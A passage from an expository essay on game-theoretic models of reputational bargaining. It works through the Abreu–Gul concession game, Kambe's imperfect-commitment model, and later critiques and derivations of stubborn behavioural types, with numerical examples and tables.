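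A player's reputation now depends on which demand she makes. If πᵢ(a) is the share of player i's behavioural types who demand a, and μᵢ(a) is the probability that a rational player i demands it, Bayes' rule gives her reputation after that demand as

zᵢπᵢ(a)/(zᵢπᵢ(a) + (1 − zᵢ)μᵢ(a)).

The more often rational players make a demand, the less convincing it becomes as a sign of a behavioural type. Suppose 0.6 is the only demand player 1 can make, each player has a prior probability of 0.01 of being a behavioural type, and both discount at 10 per cent a year. Player 2's behavioural types are equally likely to demand 0.5 or 0.7.

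If a rational player 2 always demanded 0.7, only a stubborn player would demand 0.5. A rational player 1 would then concede to 0.5 at once, so player 2 would switch to 0.5, expecting almost 0.5 instead of the 0.4 she gets from demanding 0.7. But if she always demanded 0.5, she would expect 0.43, while a rational player 1 would take a demand of 0.7 as proof of stubbornness and concede, giving her almost 0.7. In equilibrium she must therefore randomize so that both demands have the same expected payoff.

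| Player 2's demand | Probability that a rational player 2 makes it | Her reputation afterwards | Probability that player 1 concedes at once | Player 2's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.006 | 0.39 | 0.439 |
| 0.7 | 0.14 | 0.035 | 0.13 | 0.439 |

Only one pair of probabilities achieves this balance. If player 2 demanded 0.7 slightly more often, her reputation after demanding it would be lower, player 1 would concede to it less often, and it would bring her less than 0.439. She would also be demanding 0.5 less often, so that demand would be more convincing and would bring her more than 0.439. She would therefore move back towards 0.5.

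Abreu and Gul extend this reasoning to any finite sets of types on both sides. They prove in their second proposition that an equilibrium always exists and that all equilibria give the same distribution of outcomes. Player 1's plan may not be unique, however. If player 2 would answer several of player 1's demands with her own greediest demand, player 1 may be able to choose among those demands with different probabilities without changing this distribution.

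The third proposition covers extreme differences between the players. If player 1 becomes vastly more patient than player 2, her expected payoff is at least her greediest type's demand multiplied by the probability that player 2 is rational. If that demand is 0.9 and player 2 has a 1 per cent chance of being stubborn, player 1 can expect at least 0.891. Extreme differences in the priors have similar effects: if player 1's probability of being stubborn shrinks to zero while player 2's stays fixed, player 2's payoff approaches the demand of player 2's greediest type.

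### When stubbornness becomes very rare

Defenders get their sharpest prediction from the *vanishing-probability limit*, which is what equilibrium outcomes approach as the probability of behavioural types goes to zero. In the example with demands of 0.6 and 0.7 and equal priors z, the probability that player 2 concedes at once is

c₂ = 1 − z^(1 − λ₂/λ₁) = 1 − z^0.25.

The probability that player 2 concedes immediately is 0.68 when z, each player's prior probability of being stubborn, is 1 in 100. It rises to about 0.90 when z is 1 in 10,000 and about 0.97 when z is 1 in a million. Player 1's expected payoff rises from 0.505 to 0.57 and then 0.59, approaching her demand of 0.6. The total loss from delay falls from almost a tenth of the surplus to about a hundredth.

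When stubborn types are rarer, reputations take longer to build. With priors of 1 in a million, player 1's reputation takes about 104 years to reach 1. It grows by a factor of e^0.133 each year, while player 2's grows by a factor of only e^0.1, and the difference compounds over that time. For both reputations to reach 1 together, player 2's has to jump to about 32 times its original level at the start.

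As the priors shrink toward zero, a fixed ratio between them can't make up for slower growth in reputation. Suppose player 2 is always ten times as likely to be stubborn as player 1. With priors of 1 in 10,000 for player 1 and 1 in 1,000 for player 2, both reputations reach 1 at the same time and nobody concedes at the start. With priors of 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million, player 2 concedes at the start with probability 0.90.

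In the limit, then, the player whose reputation grows faster wins outright, and moderate demands make a reputation grow faster. Suppose player 1 demands no more than her Rubinstein share, so a₁ ≤ r₂/(r₁ + r₂), and player 2 makes an incompatible demand a₂ > 1 − a₁. If player 2 concedes she gets 1 − a₁, which is at least r₁/(r₁ + r₂). If player 1 concedes she gets 1 − a₂, which is less than a₁ and therefore less than r₂/(r₁ + r₂). It follows that

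r₁(1 − a₂) < r₁r₂/(r₁ + r₂) ≤ r₂(1 − a₁).

The left-hand side is what player 1 loses per year by not conceding, and the right-hand side is what player 2 loses. Since each player's concession rate must compensate her opponent for waiting, λ₂ is smaller than λ₁. Player 2's reputation for stubbornness therefore grows more slowly, and in the limit she concedes at once.

Each player can thus secure the largest demand among her behavioural types that doesn't exceed her Rubinstein share (Abreu and Gul's fifth proposition). If both sets of types are rich, meaning that they include demands close to every possible share, the two guarantees add up to almost the whole surplus, so each player must get close to her Rubinstein share. For instance, if every share is within 0.01 of some type's demand on each side, then for small enough priors each player gets at least her Rubinstein share minus 0.02, and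 at most 0.04 of the surplus is lost to delay.

The relative frequencies of the types don't affect this limit. Suppose only 1 per cent of player 1's behavioural types demand 0.5 and the rest demand 0.7. Her reputation after demanding 0.5 may start up to a hundred times lower than if all of them demanded 0.5, but a fixed factor becomes negligible when reputations take long enough to build. Player 2 might have a much better reputation after making a demand that rational players almost never make, but such demands are too rare to change player 1's expected payoff much. A modeller therefore doesn't need to know how common each type is, as long as the relevant types exist in fixed proportions.

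The limit is the same as in Rubinstein's game with frequent alternating offers, even though the players don't have to take turns. Wolitzky explains that the players' relative costs of delay determine the split in both models, through turn-taking in Rubinstein's game and through concession rates in the reputational one. A defender of stubborn types can therefore accept Rubinstein's prediction without believing that people bargain by his rules. She can also explain why rational players needn't waste 40 per cent of the surplus by both demanding 0.7. If they can also demand 0.5, either can secure that much in the limit.

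The waste usually disappears even with only a few types on each side, but the split depends on which types they are. Suppose two players are equally patient, player 1's types demand 0.6 or 0.8, and player 2's demand 0.7 or 0.9. The player with the lower demand wins the race. If player 1 demands 0.8, player 2 can demand 0.7 and leave her 0.3. If player 1 demands 0.6, she wins whichever demand player 2 makes. In the limit, player 1 gets 0.6 and player 2 gets 0.4, with no delay.

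Abreu and Gul's sixth proposition generalizes this example. Player i wins in the limit if rᵢ/(1 − aᵢ) is smaller than her opponent's. If no possible pair of demands makes the two expressions equal, the payoffs converge to a single division of the whole surplus. In 1995, Olivier Compte and Philippe Jehiel had found that delay persists in the limit in a symmetric model, where rational players imitate the lowest demand a above one half and lose 2a − 1 of the surplus. Abreu and Gul reply that this result depends on exact ties, which almost any small change to the demands would break.

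Near-ties weaken this reply when the demands are far from compatible. Suppose player 1 can demand only 0.69 and player 2 only 0.70, and they are equally patient and have equal prior probabilities of being stubborn. In the limit as these priors approach zero, player 2 concedes at once and no surplus is lost. But with priors of 1 in a million, she concedes at once with probability only 0.36, and the players lose about a quarter of the surplus on average. The priors would have to be 1 in 10³¹ for that probability to reach 0.90. Rich sets of types largely avoid the problem because they let rational players make nearly compatible demands, and a near-tie between such demands wastes little of the surplus.

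### How the probabilities have to vanish

The limit result requires offers to become frequent before the probabilities of stubbornness go to zero, as Abreu and Gul specify. The proof of Myerson's result shows why the order might matter. With a prior of 0.01, twelve steps were enough to produce a contradiction, but a prior of 1 in a million would need about 35, with offers in ever shorter intervals. For any fixed time between offers, the argument fails if the prior is small enough, and the details of the protocol may then matter again.

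The other condition is that the two priors go to zero at the same rate, so neither becomes negligible compared with the other. *Bargaining with Imperfect Commitment* (Kambe, 1994) shows what happens without this condition. In its model, both players are rational when they choose their demands, and they can demand anything. Each player i then becomes stuck with her demand with probability zᵢ and can no longer accept less, but her opponent can't see whether this has happened. If the demands are incompatible, the players enter the concession game.

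Kambe's model removes the need to list behavioural types and their frequencies. Wolitzky (2011), in *Reputational Bargaining with Minimal Knowledge of Rationality*, describes it as a model in which the players' own announcements create the types. Demands also can't act as signals, because each player makes hers before she knows whether she will be stuck with it. The model still assumes stubbornness, but only through one number for each player.

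In the main equilibrium the players make demands that add up to exactly 1 and would tie in the race between reputations. If a player asks for more, she loses the race and can expect only what her opponent's demand leaves her. If she asks for less, she simply gets less. The tie condition is −ln(z₁)/λ₁ = −ln(z₂)/λ₂. With the concession rates written out, it becomes

r₁(1 − a₂) ln z₁ = r₂(1 − a₁) ln z₂.

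Since the demands add up to 1, 1 − a₂ equals a₁, and so

a₁ = r₂ ln z₂/(r₁ ln z₁ + r₂ ln z₂).

Fanning and Wolitzky's survey has ln z₁ in the numerator instead of ln z₂. This appears to be an error, since that formula would give a smaller share to the player more likely to become stuck, and it doesn't follow from the survey's tie condition.

The players agree at once even when the probabilities of getting stuck are large. *Bargaining with imperfect commitment* (1999), the published version of Kambe's paper, lists the possibility of immediate agreement among its main findings. The split depends on how the two priors compare. The table shows player 1's share when both players are equally patient.

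| Player 1's prior | Player 2's prior | Player 1's share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.50 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.60 |
| 1 in a million | 1 in 10 million | 0.54 |
| 1 in 10¹² | 1 in 10¹³ | 0.52 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.67 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 0.67 |

Suppose both players' prior probabilities of being stubborn go to zero. If player 1 is always ten times as likely as player 2 to be stubborn, her share falls slowly towards one half, the Rubinstein split. If player 2's prior is always the square of player 1's, player 1's share stays at two thirds. Assuming "almost no stubbornness" is therefore not precise enough to predict a split, because the limit depends on how the two priors shrink relative to each other.

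Nothing in the theory explains why the two probabilities should shrink together. A defender can reply that the split is not very sensitive to them, because it depends on them only through their logarithms. In Rubinstein's game, taking ten seconds to reply instead of five reduces a player's share from a half to a third. In Kambe's model, the same reduction requires the player's chance of getting stuck to fall from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000.

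## The case against stubborn types: the stubbornness is assumed, not explained

Kambe's version of the theory describes each player's stubbornness with a single number, the chance of getting stuck with a demand. It still assumes, without explanation, that a player may be unable to back down. Critics object that this inability is what a theory of tough bargaining ought to explain.

Some of the criticism comes from people who developed the theory. Dilip Abreu later worked with Rajiv Sethi on where stubborn players might come from. In *Evolutionary stability in a reputational model of bargaining*, they write that the literature on reputation "leaves unexplained the presence of behavioral players in the first place", and that it doesn't explain the forms of irrationality it assumes or how common each one is. Fanning and Wolitzky also list the origin of commitment among the field's open questions.

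### Who does the holding out

The objection is that the theory explains tough bargaining by assuming tough bargainers. This is only partly fair. Suppose both players demand 0.6, discount at 10 per cent a year and have a prior probability of 0.01 of being behavioural types. Their reputations would reach certainty at the same time, so neither concedes at time 0. Each then concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 a year.

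A player still holding out after ten years has a reputation of 0.01 × e², or about 0.07. So about 93 in 100 such players are rational and could give in at any time. Most of the stubborn behaviour in the model is therefore rational players imitating stubborn ones, and the theory does explain why they imitate.

Bargainers hold out for 0.6 in particular because the modeller assumed a type who demands 0.6, so the model doesn't explain that demand. If there are many types, rational players choose which one to imitate depending on how patient they are, but the modeller still has to supply the list.

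Stubbornness is harder to justify as an assumption than the impatience that Rubinstein's model leaves unexplained, though a defender can answer that every theory starts from something it doesn't explain. Economists can observe impatience outside bargaining, for instance in how people save and borrow, and then use it to predict a split. A plan of always demanding 0.6 is much harder to observe outside bargaining. Unless the plan follows from something else, such as a norm of fairness or a promise to voters, citing it to explain why someone holds out for 0.6 comes close to restating the observation.

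### What it costs never to concede

Behavioural types are less irrational than their name suggests, judged by how much they lose. In the same game, each player's reputation reaches 1 after ln(100)/0.2, or about 23 years. Until then a rational player is indifferent between conceding and waiting, so she expects 0.4 whether she concedes on the first day or plans to wait the full 23 years and then concede. A behavioural type acts like the rational player who waits 23 years, except that she doesn't concede at the end.

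That difference matters only if her opponent is also a behavioural type, which has probability 0.01, because a rational opponent would have conceded by then. Against such an opponent, a rational player takes 0.4 after 23 years, which is worth 0.04 at the start, and a behavioural type gets nothing. Never conceding therefore lowers her expected payoff by 0.01 × 0.04 = 0.0004, to 0.3996.

Abreu and Gul's formula for the payoff of a player who never concedes gives the same answer. It multiplies her demand by the chance that her opponent concedes at each moment, discounted to the start:

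0.6 × ∫₀ᵀ 0.2e^(−0.2t) × e^(−0.1t) dt = 0.4 × (1 − e^(−0.3T)) = 0.3996, with T = 23.03.

When both players demand a and have the same prior z and the same discount rate, a behavioural type's expected payoff is lower than a rational player's by a fraction z^(a/(1−a)). The discount rate does not affect this fraction because less patient players also concede faster. The table shows the behavioural type's expected payoff.

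| | Both demand 0.55 | Both demand 0.6 | Both demand 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational player, any prior | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Behavioural type, prior 0.01 | 0.448 | 0.3996 | 0.29999 |
| Behavioural type, prior 0.1 | 0.423 | 0.387 | 0.299 |
| Behavioural type, prior 0.3 | 0.347 | 0.334 | 0.282 |

Surprisingly, stubbornness hurts a player less when demands are higher. Sanktjohanser explains that players with higher demands concede more slowly, so the point at which a stubborn player would want to concede, but can't, comes later. With demands of 0.7 and a prior of 0.01, it comes after 61 years.

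These numbers weaken the argument that people would lose too much by being so stubborn. When stubbornness is rare, never giving in barely changes a person's average payoff. But after 23 years she knows that her opponent will never concede, and she still turns down 0.4 to get nothing. Her plan is therefore far from subgame perfect, even though she will rarely reach that point.

The calculation also covers only the refusal to concede, and takes the demand as given. Someone who opens by asking for 0.3 when she could have had half loses 40 per cent of the payoff available to her. And even where stubbornness lowers the payoff by only 0.0004, a small loss doesn't give anyone a reason to be stubborn.

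### A payoff for following the plan

A theorist can make a behavioural type rational by changing its payoff function. Weinstein and Yildiz (2012), in *Reputation Without Commitment in Finitely-Repeated Games*, describe how this works for the tit-for-tat player in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. She gets a payoff of 1 if she follows tit-for-tat and 0 if she doesn't, so she maximises her payoff by following it.

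A theorist can write a payoff function that makes any plan rational, whether the bargainer never accepts a share below 0.6 or concedes on arbitrary dates. Such a function makes her rational in a formal sense, but it gives no reason to expect one plan rather than another, so her behaviour remains unexplained.

Weinstein and Yildiz use a narrower standard to explain why economists called some of these types "crazy". In an ordinary repeated game, a player's payoff is the discounted sum of what she earns in each round. The literature sometimes used "crazy" for types whose payoffs aren't such a sum, or types that the modeller simply assumes will follow a plan. A payoff that rewards tit-for-tat isn't such a sum, because what the player gets for cooperating today depends on what her opponent did yesterday. If a theorist may change only player 1's earnings within a round, and everyone knows their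 own earnings, the only committed types that result are one who always cooperates and one who always defects, and neither affects how rational players behave.

By this standard, some behavioural types aren't crazy. A chain store that always fights new competitors may enjoy each fight. A bargainer who would rather have no deal than accept less than 0.6 is acting on her preferences when she refuses 0.4.

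Weinstein and Yildiz also offer a more generous reading, in which behavioural types stand for psychological quirks or for motives from outside the game, such as protecting a reputation in other dealings. This is a better defence than a payoff for following the plan, because someone could check it. A union negotiator who holds out because other employers are watching should be more flexible in talks that nobody else will hear about. But then her stubbornness responds to incentives, and a model with fixed plans leaves this out. (Weinstein and Yildiz go on to construct players who follow such plans with ordinary payoffs, though these players don't know their own payoffs.)

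### Letting the stubborn player choose her demand

Behavioural types can't respond to incentives, so their demands can never come as a surprise, which is why the theory has a single equilibrium. Fanning and Wolitzky count this as an advantage of assuming stubbornness rather than explaining it, because it limits signalling and the number of equilibria. A critic would say that the modeller has assumed away the difficulty that private information creates in other bargaining models.

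Sanktjohanser tests how much depends on this by letting the stubborn type choose its demand. Her example is Theresa May, who announced "red lines" in the Brexit negotiations, such as leaving the single market. May chose these lines herself, but she would have lost support in Parliament and in her party if she had retreated from them, and the other side couldn't be sure how much. In the model, each player knows from the start whether she is stubborn, and both players simultaneously announce any demands they like. Afterwards, only a rational player can concede.

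With this one change, the model no longer gives a single prediction. If the players are equally patient and each is stubborn with probability 0.1, there is an equilibrium in which both types randomize between demanding 1/3 and 4/5. A rational player's expected payoff is then 0.371 and a stubborn player's is 0.362, although each would get 0.5 if both players demanded half.

They avoid demanding half because of what their opponents would conclude. In this equilibrium, an opponent takes anyone who makes an unexpected demand to be certainly rational, and refuses to concede if his own demand is incompatible with it. A player who asked for half would do well against an opponent who demanded 1/3. But about 63 per cent of the time she would meet a demand of 4/5, and then she would get only 0.2 if she is rational and nothing if she is stubborn. On average she would get 0.34 if rational and 0.21 if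 stubborn, in both cases less than by keeping to the expected demands.

Making stubbornness rarer doesn't determine what the players get. As its probability goes to zero, players who randomize between demanding 1/3 and 4/5 of the surplus expect about 0.41 each, while players who randomize between demanding 0.05 and 0.96 expect about 0.06. Sanktjohanser shows that symmetric equilibria of this kind can give each player any payoff between 0 and 1/2. If the two players may behave differently, any division of the surplus is possible.

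Sanktjohanser also finds equilibria in which demands reveal who is stubborn. If half of players are stubborn, the stubborn ones may demand 1/3 while the rational ones demand 4/5. Stubborn players demand less because they lose more from a deadlock. A rational player gives in immediately to a demand of 1/3, so only negotiations between two rational players drag on. In Abreu and Gul's model, by contrast, holding out makes a player look more stubborn.

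Other results in the same paper support the defenders of stubborn types. If some players are behavioural types of the old kind, who demand half whatever anyone thinks of them, then every equilibrium in which rational and stubborn players make the same demands approaches an equal split as all stubbornness becomes rare. An opponent can no longer dismiss a demand for half as a bluff, because some players always make it. But if the old types all demand more than half, many outcomes remain possible.

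Kambe's model keeps its single prediction even though his players choose their demands, because they choose before they know whether they will be stuck. Stubborn players can therefore have some choice without undoing the prediction, as long as they don't choose their demands after learning that they are stubborn. May probably knew that she was, or at least knew more about it than the other side. In a case like hers, the standard assumption is wrong on the point that produces the result. The assumption fits better for someone who believes in equal shares and would ask for half in any negotiation.

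### When every type is tempted

A critic might go further and require that every type, including the one others imitate, can gain from breaking her commitment. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei 2020) does this in a model of trust rather than bargaining, and shows what can happen to a theory of reputation without fixed plans.

A very patient seller meets a new buyer in each period. If the buyer doesn't trust her, both get 0. If he does, she earns 1 from low effort and 1 − θ from high effort, where θ is her cost of effort. The buyer gains b from high effort and loses c from low effort, so he trusts her only if he expects high effort with probability at least γ = c/(b + c). Only the seller knows θ, but everyone knows it is above zero, so when a buyer trusts her, every type of seller would earn more in that period from low effort.

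If the seller could bind herself, she would promise high effort with probability γ, which is just enough to win trust. This would give her 1 − γθ, her *commitment payoff*. Pei proves that without any commitment types, the most she can get in equilibrium is approximately

(1 − γθ) × (1 − θ₁)/(1 − γθ₁),

where θ₁ is the lowest cost that buyers think possible. The second factor is always below 1.

For example, suppose buyers gain and lose equal amounts, so γ is one half, and the seller's cost is either 0.2 or 0.6.

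| Seller's cost | Payoff if she could commit | Best payoff when buyers don't know her cost | Best payoff when buyers know her cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.40 |

The high-cost seller still gains a lot from the buyers' doubt, because they may take her for the low-cost one. The low-cost seller has nobody better to imitate, so she can't get more than 0.8, the most she could get if buyers knew her cost. She could also copy the high-cost seller, so doing that can't earn her more than 0.8 either. If buyers always trusted a seller who put in high effort half the time, the low-cost seller would get 0.9 by copying that behaviour. To bring this down to 0.8, buyers have to withhold trust in a ninth of all periods, which hurts both types of seller. This loss almost disappears if the lowest possible cost is close to zero.

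A commitment type removes the limit by assumption, because she never compares her plan with anyone else's. In a version where buyer and seller move simultaneously, adding a type who mechanically follows the ideal promise guarantees a patient rational seller nearly her commitment payoff in every equilibrium. But Pei questions whether such a type is plausible. Someone who randomized like this regardless of history would have to be indifferent among all outcomes, so she would not mind exerting effort and would gain nothing from a sale.

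Pei (2019), in an earlier draft of *Trust and Betrayals*, says that economists usually see commitment behaviour as one of the "modeling shortcuts" for reaching high payoffs, not as a realistic description of people. Pei also acknowledges that without it, tempted sellers can still reach high payoffs, but the theory no longer rules out equilibria in which buyers never trust them and they get nothing. When buyers move first, as in the main model, commitment types don't rule out those equilibria either.

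Pei's formula does not apply to bargaining, because a bargainer faces the same opponent throughout and an accepted offer ends the game. But Pei's result resembles what Sanktjohanser finds in a bargaining model. In both cases, the theory no longer gives a single prediction once the player whom others imitate has incentives of her own.

### A small doubt that decides everything

The remaining objection is that even a tiny chance of stubbornness, as small as 1 per cent or one in a million, can determine how two people divide the whole surplus. Abreu and Gul admit this, but reply that some small feature has to determine the division, and claim only that irrationality is "perhaps as worthy of attention" as impatience.

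They prefer a slight doubt because it can grow into near certainty, but this seldom happens in the model. The average reputation of all the players who started, counting those who have conceded as 0, always equals the prior. A reputation that starts at 0.01 can therefore reach one half in at most 2 cases in 100. In the game with demands of 0.6, both players have to hold out for almost 20 years to reach that level, and only one negotiation in 2,500 lasts that long. Half of the negotiations end within 21 months, when a player who is still holding out has a reputation of about 0.014.

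Bargainers in the model hardly ever become convinced that they face a stubborn opponent. The possibility matters because they look ahead to a time when they would be convinced, just as Rubinstein's players look ahead to rounds they never reach. This makes the two theories more alike than Abreu and Gul's argument suggests.

Abreu and Gul also answer that stubbornness may not be rare, and many of their results hold for any prior. If stubbornness is common, there is no worry that a tiny cause has a large effect, but the behavioural types are harder to defend. With a prior of 0.3 and demands of 0.6, never conceding lowers a player's payoff by a sixth. The predicted split also depends more on how common each type is.

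Models with doubts about valuations have many equilibria, and Abreu and Gul also count it in their model's favour that it doesn't. But replacing those doubts with doubts about stubbornness isn't enough to rule them out. In Sanktjohanser's model, players are unsure only about who can concede, and there are still many equilibria because a stubborn player who chooses her own demand has to consider how her opponent will interpret it.

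## Can stubbornness be derived from rational or evolved behaviour?

Some theorists accept the critics' complaint but want to keep the stubborn players. They try to explain the stubbornness by a player's beliefs, her preferences or the success of people like her. To be useful, such a derivation must still give a single prediction, which Sanktjohanser's model does not.

### A rational twin for every plan

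Weinstein and Yildiz (2016) study games repeated a fixed number of times. For any plan that a behavioural type might follow, they construct a "twin", a player who follows the same plan because she has no other reasonable choice. The twin is free to take any action, and her payoff is the sum of what she earns in each round. Only her possible earnings in each round and her beliefs are unusual.

The exact term for a reasonable plan is *rationalizable*. To find the rationalizable plans, we list every plan for every type of player and cross out any that isn't a best reply to any belief the type could hold, given what she knows. We then cross out plans that are best replies only if the opponent might use a plan already crossed out, and repeat this step until no more can be crossed out. This assumes less than equilibrium does, because players needn't predict each other correctly. Many plans usually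 remain. If only one does, the player must follow it in every equilibrium.

Weinstein and Yildiz illustrate their theorem with a repeated prisoners' dilemma. In each round, each player gets 5 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, she gets 6 and the other gets 0. As in the model of Kreps and colleagues, player 2 thinks there is a small chance, say 1 per cent, that player 1 can only play tit-for-tat. Weinstein and Yildiz replace this type with one for whom tit-for-tat is the only rationalizable plan.

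The twin believes that her payoffs depend on who her opponent is. Against an ordinary rational player 2, she earns 0 in every round whatever either of them does. But she also thinks there is a small chance she faces one of several unusual opponents, against whom her choices affect her payoffs. She therefore plans only for those opponents, much as a voter who cares only about the result of an election needs to consider only the case of a tie.

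The unusual opponents can be very rare. If the modeller lets the total probability of anything unusual rise from 1 per cent to 1.1 per cent, the twin can have only one rationalizable plan even when she is more than 90 per cent sure that she faces the ordinary player 2.

Against an unusual opponent, the twin's payoff in each round has two parts. She gets a small amount λ if she makes the right move for her, though at first she doesn't know which move that is. She gets the much larger amount 1 − λ if her opponent makes a particular move. In the last round, she is certain she will get this larger amount if she has followed tit-for-tat throughout, and expects a chance of at most one half if she has departed from it. In earlier rounds, she thinks her moves don't affect her chance of getting it.

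With ten rounds, λ can be 0.05. A twin who departs from tit-for-tat before the last round then gives up at least 0.475 in expected reward and can gain at most 0.45 from better luck with her own moves. In the last round she has no later reward to work for, but by then she has learned from her opponent's earlier moves which move is right for her. Weinstein and Yildiz arrange her beliefs so that this is always the move tit-for-tat prescribes. The unusual opponents also have reasons for their behaviour, which involve still more types, and a long game needs a great many of them.

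The ordinary players face the same uncertainty as before. Player 2 still thinks there is a 1 per cent chance of meeting tit-for-tat, and Weinstein and Yildiz prove that rational players have the same equilibria in both models. They add that a researcher who saw only how people played could hardly tell the two models apart.

### Two limits, and the step to bargaining

The theorem counters the objection that reputation models need players who can't be rational. It doesn't show which kinds of stubbornness to expect, because the same construction produces a rational player who follows any given plan. Fanning and Wolitzky take this as some support for models that allow a wide variety of types at once.

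The twin also has the payoffs of a different game, not of a slightly altered prisoners' dilemma. Weinstein and Yildiz show that small differences in payoffs would not stop the players from defecting. In the example, defecting earns 1 more than cooperating, whatever the opponent does. If everyone knows that all payoffs are within 0.4 of those in the example, defecting still earns at least 0.2 more. The usual backward argument from the last round then applies, and the players always defect, however long the game is and whatever else they believe.

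This second theorem applies to any game that is *dominance-solvable*, meaning that repeatedly crossing out dominated moves in a single round leaves each player with one move. If payoffs can vary only slightly in such a game, reputation has no effect. But a fixed 1 per cent chance that a player plays tit-for-tat leads to cooperation in nearly every round of a sufficiently long game. Many slightly different players therefore can't replace the few very different ones that reputation depends on.

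The other limit is that the twins don't know their own payoffs. That makes sense for someone buying a used car, who may learn from the seller's eagerness what the car is worth, but less sense for two people dividing a sum of money. Weinstein and Yildiz don't know whether their theorem would still hold if every player knew her own payoffs. They could still construct twins for some plans, but perhaps not for all, and they could no longer construct a twin who is indifferent only when she faces an ordinary opponent.

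Abreu and Gul's bargainers also have no last round, but Weinstein and Yildiz think they could extend their construction to infinite games if the twins stay committed for a long but finite time. That would be enough for the concession game. In the earlier example with demands of 0.6 and 0.7, both reputations reach 1 after 34.5 years. A stubborn player who planned to give in after 45 years would have the same effect as one who never gave in, because no rational opponent would wait the remaining 10.5 years for her to concede.

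A more serious obstacle is that bargaining isn't a repeated game. The twin earns something in every round and learns from her opponent's actions, whereas two people dividing a surplus earn nothing until they agree, which ends the game. Weinstein and Yildiz call their theorem a first step and leave bargaining models to later work, so they don't supply a twin for someone who always demands 0.6.

### Players who would rather have no deal

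A bargainer may hold out for 0.6 because she prefers no deal to a smaller share. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Deepal Basak in which each player has a private reservation value, either low or high. A share at or above this value is worth its full amount to her, and a smaller share is worse than nothing. *Bargaining under Almost Complete Information* (Basak, 2022) analyses a similar model in which a share below the reservation value is worth zero.

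Suppose two players are equally patient, so the Rubinstein split is one half, and player 1 may have a threshold of 0.6. If she does, she refuses anything less, but she also never asks for more. To see why, suppose player 2 knew her threshold. Player 1 might threaten to refuse 0.6 and wait for 0.65, but the threat isn't credible, because delay hurts her as much as it hurts player 2 and her patience alone would earn her only half. Player 2 therefore offers exactly 0.6, and she accepts. Economists call this the "deal me out" result, in which a bargainer who can refuse gets just enough to make her accept.

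Basak shows that the same limit holds when player 2 is unsure of the threshold and offers are frequent. Every type of player 1 would accept 0.6, so player 2 never agrees to give her more. Basak also assumes that nobody makes demands that every possible opponent would always reject. A player with the high threshold then always demands exactly 0.6 and accepts nothing less. She behaves just like Abreu and Gul's behavioural type, but her behaviour is optimal at every moment.

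The equilibrium is unique because this player keeps demanding 0.6 whatever player 2 might conclude about her threshold. She won't take less even if he decides it is low, and she can't get more even if he becomes certain it is high. She therefore acts as a behavioural type would, and the rest of the analysis proceeds as in the concession game.

All this depends on a jump in value at the threshold, where a share of 0.59 is worth nothing and a share of 0.6 is worth 0.6. Basak also considers a player for whom the value rises gradually from zero, so that a share x is worth (x − 0.6)/0.4. A share of 0.61 is then worth only 0.025 to her. At a discount rate of 10 per cent, a year's delay reduces its value to her by about 0.002, compared with 0.058 if she valued the share in full.

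Because she now loses so little from delay near the threshold, she can hold out for more. If player 2 knew her threshold, she would get 0.8, which is her 0.6 plus half of the remaining 0.4. She now has a lot to lose if he mistakes her for someone with a low threshold. He can therefore threaten to draw that conclusion from any unexpected demand, which makes many equilibria possible again.

The gradual version describes an ordinary seller. If her house is worth 6 to her and she sells it for 6.1, she gains 0.1, not 6.1. Private information about costs and valuations, the kind economists study most, therefore doesn't turn people into the stubborn types that Abreu and Gul's theory requires. Those types get no value from a share just below some threshold, but value the whole of a share just above it.

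### When voters set the threshold

Basak's example of such a person is a politician. Two party leaders bargain over a policy, and the public leans towards one of them. If that leader gives up too much, a rival can call her a sellout and beat her in her party's next primary, so a deal beyond the limit is worth nothing to her. Small concessions go unnoticed and bring no further penalty. Basak cites a task force of American political scientists, which reported in 2013 that lawmakers may reject a compromise for this reason, even when it would improve on current policy.

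If both leaders know which way the public leans, the favoured one gets her threshold at once. Basak then supposes that each leader has a small chance of not knowing. A leader who knows that the public is against him can now exaggerate how badly his supporters would take a compromise, hoping that his opponent doesn't know which way the public leans. This leads to a war of attrition with a single equilibrium. At least one of the leaders gives in immediately on learning that the public is against her, while the other may hold out for some time. Leaders who don't know the public mood hold out longest, partly because they might lose their seats if they give in.

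When ignorance is rare, there is usually very little exaggeration. Suppose the leaders are equally patient, the public is equally likely to lean either way, and each leader has a 1 per cent chance of not knowing which way it leans. The left leader's supporters insist on at least 0.8 when the public is on her side, and the right leader's supporters insist on at least 0.6 when it is on his. Under Basak's formulas, a right leader who knows that the public is against him gives in at once with probability 0.996, and a left leader who knows that it is against her always gives in at once.

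Basak also proves that, however small the chance of ignorance, some thresholds would stop one of the leaders from ever giving in at once. But these thresholds may have to be extreme. In the example, the left leader's supporters would have to insist on about 99.8 per cent of what is at stake.

Unlike in Abreu and Gul's model, where behavioural types are rare, one of the two leaders here nearly always has a real reason not to give way, and there is only a small probability that somebody doesn't know it. Since the public can't favour both sides, at most one leader is truly committed, and the two always agree in the end. The committed leader also expects a higher payoff than an uninformed one, because she knows that her opponent can't be committed. A behavioural type, by contrast, does slightly worse than the rational players who imitate her.

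Strict supporters can weaken a leader. If everyone knows how the public leans, her supporters' higher threshold simply gets her a better deal. If the public's leaning is uncertain, the higher threshold also makes her reputation grow more slowly, as a higher demand does in the concession game.

Once stubbornness has a cause such as public opinion, theorists can ask how evidence about that cause would affect bargaining. Basak (2024), in *Social Value of Public Information in Bargaining*, studies two players who are each unsure whether the other is committed. If public information can't change which player is stronger, information about the weaker player has no effect on the players' expected welfare, and information about the stronger one reduces it.

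The example with demands of 0.6 and 0.7 shows why. With both priors at 0.01, player 1 is the stronger player, and player 2 concedes at once with probability 0.68. Suppose an opinion poll will change player 1's probability of being stubborn to either 0.005 or 0.015, with equal probability. Player 2 then concedes at once with probability 0.47 after the lower figure and 0.77 after the higher one, or 0.62 on average. The lower figure reduces the chance of concession by more than the higher one raises it, so player 1's expected payoff falls from 0.505 to about 0.485, while player 2's stays at 0.4. A poll that revealed for certain whether player 1 is stubborn would do better, since Fanning and Wolitzky report that fully informative signals lead to immediate agreement in Basak's model.

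### Evolution and the cost of thinking

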